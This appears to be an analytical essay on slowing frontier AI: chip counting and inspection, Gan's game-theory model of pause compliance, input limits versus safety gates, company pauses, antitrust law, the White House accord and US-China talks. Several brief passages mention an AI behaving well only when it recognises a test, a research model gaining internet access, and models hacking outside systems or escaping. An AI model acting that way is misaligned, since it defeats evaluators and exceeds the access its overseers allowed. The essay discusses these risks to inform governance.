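**Counting chips.** Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can record new ones as they leave and track them to their buyers. To find chips already in use, governments would search sales and customs records, question owners and draw on their intelligence agencies. The draft treaty would require any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

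A chip count can miss smuggled chips and chips sold before the count began. If a country with a million H100s hid just 1% of them, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 10,000 hidden chips could finish a training run at the treaty's upper limit in about three days.

**Monitoring data centres.** Satellites can show large buildings and the heat they give off, and electricity records can show unusual demand. Inspectors can then visit and check the chips against the owner's declaration. These methods could miss a data centre disguised as an ordinary factory, or training spread across many small sites. Counting the chips correctly also doesn't show what they are being used for.

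**Inspecting training runs.** Inspectors need to tell whether computers are training an AI or just running one, and whether any training is permitted. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm could be a sign of banned research.

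A developer might disguise one large training run as several small ones. Some modern training also looks much like ordinary use, because the model spends most of its time producing answers and learns from the results. Inspectors who see enough of the code to tell the difference may also see trade or military secrets.

Evaluators working inside an AI company can notice problems that counting chips would not reveal, such as staff ignoring a safety rule or a training method that rewards deception. Amodei wants evaluators to examine training as it happens, not only finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

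Evaluators cannot inspect a project they don't know about, and they may miss what the company hides from them. They could also have too much to read. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts. Leicht warns that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even embedded evaluators may struggle to tell whether the work is safe.

Using all four methods makes cheating harder, because a project that hides its chips must also hide its electricity use and its researchers. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project under Plan A to have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

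### How a limit weakens over time

A limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. The draft treaty's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks, outside any monitored facility. After about three years, a secret project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' former compute could likewise match their former models.

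Single discoveries can also cause sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. To keep pace with them, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and might eventually have to monitor home computers.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter argued that publishing all research would make a dangerously efficient algorithm more likely, and wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. Kokotajlo replied that these limits would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm, since each could then run it without the other knowing.

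Growing compute can also undermine a pause even if nobody breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop capability research but keep installing chips, doubling their compute every six months. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader, but this help shrinks as the gap narrows, so catching a leader that has stopped would take 12 months rather than six.

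If the follower waits a year before it starts to cheat, it has four times as much compute and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has less time to respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, a race is worth 1, and cheating without getting caught in time is worth 3.2. If p is the chance of getting caught, compliance pays when

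3.2(1 − p) + p ≤ 2.5,

which is true when p is at least 32%. Inspectors who would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month will catch it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). They therefore need m to be at least 0.383/w.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while restraint raises it by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months, the follower can catch up in less time than that.

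| Gan's example | Last month in which both would comply |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan's pause could last its planned 36 months if monitoring were half the price, because anyone who started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the planned restart.

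Gan made up the payoffs for illustration, so the dates do not predict how long a real treaty would last. When he uses the catastrophe risks from his own scenario instead, both countries would comply only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, even though in the model the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts.

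The model's mechanism is more reliable than its dates. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need cheap monitoring, a fast response or a limit on the number of chips. In the model, the time a follower needs to catch up would stop falling if compute stopped growing. One commenter on Plan A prefers limiting chips, and guesses that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could provide 15 to 30 more years even if algorithms kept improving.

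### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht complains that people call for pacing although "no one knows what that means". He distinguishes three mechanisms. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, as the draft treaty does with training compute. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue, as Amodei's tests would. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given time. Leicht would combine them in sequence.

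Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but companies may be able to get around them. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. If a law required such a shift, a company could report some of its research as serving customers. The limit would also hold back harmless projects that need the same chips.

A safety gate causes little delay if models pass quickly, but it could stop development for years if nobody knows how to build a model that passes. The gate protects people only if the test works, and it could cause delay without making anyone safer if an AI behaves well only when it recognises a test. Speed limits don't require regulators to define a safe model, but regulators must be able to measure progress, and a developer could hide some of a model's abilities to stay under the limit.

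The choice matters even more if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, racing by both countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if only the leading country adopts a rule:

| Rule for the leading country | Risk from the leader, ignoring the rival | Total risk with a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | 97% |
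| Research must use older models | 68% | 87% |

The ceiling and the rule about older models slow the leader late in the process, when its models are most dangerous, and that gives the rival time to catch up. By contrast, devoting 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout lowers the total risk to 41%. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period, although Gan did not test a wait of 60 or 90 days.

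These results depend on the assumption that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. They still support Amodei's combination of a domestic speed limit with export controls on chips and better protection of research secrets. In the model, the rival takes about three months longer to catch up if it learns from the leader half as quickly.

### Risk removed, benefits lost and power given

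| | Risk it could remove | Benefits it forgoes | Power it gives the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Most, if it lasts and research limits work | More capable general AI, perhaps for decades | Very great, over chips and research worldwide |
| Plan A | Much, if the deal survives | Superintelligence for about ten years | Great, but two rivals watch each other |
| Amodei's principles | Some, depending on the tests and on China | Weeks or months per model, or longer if one fails | Considerable, since officials can block a model |
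| *Pacing the Frontier* | None until someone uses the tools | Almost none | Little at first |

A longer halt removes more risk only if it holds everywhere. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the less careful country keeps going afterwards, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

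The longer a proposal delays advanced AI, the more benefits are lost. By the earlier rough arithmetic, which counts only people alive today, a one-year delay must lower the extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. A six-week delay would have to lower it by less than 0.1 points, Plan A's ten-year delay by about 7.5, and a 20-year halt by about 15. On these grounds, someone who puts the risk at 5% could support the six-week delay but not Plan A, while someone who puts it at 50% could support all three if each lowered the risk enough.

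This probably overstates the downside of Plan A, because from 2035 people would have AI as good as top experts. In an introduction to the plan, Rodriguez and Cox also expect economic growth to remain extremely fast.

A comparison of the proposals should also cover who would gain power and how they could abuse it. The draft treaty's council could stop almost anyone from building frontier AI, and its members might be slow to give up that power. Under Plan A, public research would help outsiders notice abuse, but the same two governments would dominate. Amodei wants officials to follow a clear procedure before they block a model, because they could otherwise favour one company or punish a political opponent. Even the modest tools that the employees want include chip monitoring, which a government could use to spy on its critics.

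### Calling for a slowdown without saying what to slow

People who agree that AI should slow down may want to limit different things: the growth of training compute, the improvement of algorithms, or only how much AI helps build its successors. It is a mistake to endorse a slowdown without saying which of these it would slow, because progress in one can continue when another stops.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, for a combined twelvefold gain. If governments froze training compute, algorithms would still bring a threefold gain each year. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step, AI would keep advancing at 44% of its former speed. To halve the speed by limiting compute alone, governments would have to cut compute growth from 300% a year to about 15%.

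A freeze might slow AI more than this if researchers also need large amounts of compute to discover better algorithms. One commenter on Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Any promise that a compute limit will halve the speed of AI progress therefore relies on a forecast of how quickly algorithms will improve under that limit.

The same vagueness makes it hard to tell which policies people support. By signing *Pacing the Frontier*, many employees showed that they want governments to be able to slow automated AI development, but not that they support a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, a 90-day wait or a pause until 2040.

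## Judging whether companies and states would hold back

Many people who consider AI dangerous still oppose slowing it, because they expect whoever slows down to lose the lead to someone less careful. This is the strongest practical argument against restriction. OpenAI may fear losing to Meta, and the United States may fear losing to China. The United States can bind all its companies with a single law, but no authority can bind both it and China.

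Both versions assume that the rival would keep going, that it would take less care, and that whoever finishes first decides what happens next.

### What the companies said

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone: doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that the world needs.

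In a post the following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The company also said in the post that AI might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. In July, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement on pacing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

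The endorsements of Amodei's essay on 12 September were vaguer. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The posts Berkowitz quotes don't include a speed, date or condition.

### What the companies did

OpenAI has paused some of its own work. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, Axios reported. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. During that pause, on 29 September, OpenAI still unveiled a new personal assistant and other products, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution"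 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, show that a company can stop briefly while its rivals carry on. But OpenAI was dealing with its own safety problems, and the pauses were much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also promised a longer delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors do not always punish caution.

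Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will pass before people lose control, and calculates that the waits would delay this by 84 days in total. The actual delay might be only half that, because researchers could keep using the old model during each wait.

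### Stopping before anyone else does

If every company promises to slow down only once the others do, none of them will slow down, even if all are sincere. One way out is Irving's trial pause, in which one company stops and then restarts if no others follow. Irving also argues that a conditional promise may be no easier to obtain than a simple pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

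A trial pause also limits what the company can lose. Suppose it is two months ahead and stops for one month. If its rival joins in, they can negotiate a longer pause. If not, the company restarts with a one-month lead. Pausing may also be useful even if the rival doesn't join, as it was in Gan's race model.

Online, people call the more drastic demand SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander opposes making it the main demand. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that if governments won't agree to a global pause, the companies that care most about alignment should first try to agree on one among themselves. If that fails, his fallback plan is to race ahead and use the lead for safety work.

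Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that the fallback plan works the same way as an openly nationalistic one. In both, people who think they are the good side speed up to be first. Several companies can believe this about themselves at once, and then they all speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagrees with Alexander, but notes that the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

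### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these deals, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

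He considers a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but large if the companies make a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a formal agreement but still risky. The features that make a pause dependable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made a deal.

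Courts may not accept safety as a defense for agreements that limit competition. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and lost. A company that lost a similar case could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of steps a company takes by itself, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a model, but much less clearly true of a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI.

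Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law that makes every frontier developer stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Regulators could also publish guidance on which safety agreements they would tolerate. Such guidance would help with more than pauses. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says that fear of lawsuits may also discourage joint safety testing and information sharing (Felstead, 2025).

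### Whether the leaders want to freeze a race they are winning

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that he puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slower progress, and it did not delay its share sale. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

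Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply for one. If Anthropic's investors paid evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators would depend on the company in another way. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* suggests that safety rules would protect established companies from open models, much as drug companies would protect themselves from generics by designing a very expensive approval process for them.

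The charge is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Audits have fixed costs that small companies can less easily afford, and a power to block releases would mostly hurt developers that publish their weights. But Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same rule would delay the leader while followers caught up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

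OpenAI, which Karpf says was losing to Anthropic, also endorsed pacing. It postponed its share sale, and Altman said the company should first be able to "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

The companies' mixed motives are a good reason for someone else to write the rules and pay the evaluators, but we can't judge from them whether slower development would be safer.

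### What Washington has agreed to

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

1. monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems;
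2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, and none of its four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories did write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

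The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report illustrated the weakness of relying on internal controls.

Members of Congress have drafted stronger rules. By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a Great American AI Act. In the same week, OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework that would build on state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Sanders's proposed ban went further. In September, worried members begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that it could act. But on 30 November, Amodei was still offering only an early outline of possible legislation.

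Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China. These bills could give the United States more time, but they would not make American companies use it for safety. A speed limit on every American company would answer the argument that a company can't slow down because its domestic rivals would race ahead, since none could legally do so. It would not answer the same argument about China.

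### What the United States and China have said to each other

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September 2026, where Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, the two countries could also continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). The leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. Either government could use such a hotline to warn the other about an escaped model, but it does not limit what either may build.

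Just after the summit, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also rejected working with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot". Three days later, he said governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

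His officials were less dismissive in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Neither president had changed his public position by 19 November, when they attended a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety.

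TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict its access to chips. This could look to Beijing like a request to stay behind permanently. China might still accept a more equal agreement.

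### How much time the American lead could buy

Trump says the lead is large, but the comparisons of open and closed models described earlier suggest that it is between three and ten months, unless American companies are holding back much stronger models.

Suppose China keeps its present pace and the United States slows down. The table shows how long the American lead would last.

| American pace compared with China's | Three-month lead | Eight-month lead |
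|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 16 months |
| Complete stop | 3 months | 8 months |

However the United States uses up its lead, American AI is delayed by the length of that lead, three months in one column and eight in the other. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which the United States probably couldn't provide alone without falling behind. The national version of the rivalry argument is therefore strong against a long American slowdown but weak against a delay of a few weeks.

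The American lead might last longer if Chinese developers learn from American ones. Suppose 40% of China's pace depends on American progress. If the United States went half as fast, China would slow to 80% of its former pace. A three-month lead would last ten months instead of six, and the slowdown would delay American progress by five months over that time.

### Whether winning helps if nobody can control the result

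If neither the United States nor China could control superintelligence, it would hardly matter which one built it first. People who want to "beat China" usually assume that the winner would control what it built.

A partial loss of control makes the choice harder. Suppose a rushed American project would finish first 95% of the time and would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if it did. A more careful project would cut that risk to 10%, but would finish first only 70% of the time. A Chinese project that finished first would have a 25% chance of killing everyone in either case.

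| | America rushes | America takes more care |
|---|---|---|
| America finishes first and everyone dies | 19% | 7% |
| China finishes first and everyone dies | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| Total risk of extinction | 20.25% | 14.5% |
| China finishes first and people survive | 3.75% | 22.5% |

More care lowers the risk of extinction by 5.75 percentage points, even though this example assumes China is less careful. It also raises the chance of a Chinese victory that people survive by 18.75 points. Care is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks such a victory would be less than about 31% as bad as extinction. If care lowered the American risk only to 18%, the total risk would barely change, and rushing would be better for anyone who strongly prefers an American victory.

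The case for racing therefore depends on how much the extra care would achieve and on what China would do. Fear of a rival can also outlast the reason for it. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI scientist quoted by Axios, compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warns that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. That project began partly because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. It continued even though American investigators had found by the end of 1944 that Germany was not close to building one.

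### When restraint has drawn restraint

ABC News reports that Amodei compares a limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side with a deterrent. He thinks the easiest agreement would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

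The missile caps were negotiated, but one side has sometimes acted first. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty.

Other attempts at restraint failed. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and invited the United States to join him, but it kept testing, and he resumed in 1987. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

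These cases suggest that a rival is more likely to match restraint when it has little use for what it gives up. AI companies would give up a possible lead in their most valuable technology, and an AI project might be easier to hide than missiles that were supposed to be withdrawn. Rivals are therefore least likely to match restraint when it matters most, unless each side can check on the other.

There is at least one small example of an AI company matching another's commitment. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than giving up a lead, so this is only weak evidence that a company would match a long pause.

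### Mistaking support for a commitment, or a refusal for a final answer

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and by July he had announced a new AI company, xAI. His support for the pause may have been sincere, but it did not mean he would stay out of the race.

A commitment says what someone will do and when, and it is more reliable if outsiders can check it and breaking it has serious consequences. In its June statement, Anthropic set a condition that nobody could yet meet, which was verified restraint by its rivals. Its 14-day wait is a real commitment, though a small one. Xi's calls for human control of AI are also only statements of support until China accepts a limit that others can check.

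A refusal to hold back may also be temporary. Trump rejected brakes on AI because, he said, the danger is a hoax and the United States is far ahead. A serious accident could undermine the first reason, and one strong Chinese model could undermine the second. His term also ends in January 2029. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but four years later he signed a treaty with it that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases. The treaty didn't last either, because the United States withdrew from it in 2019.
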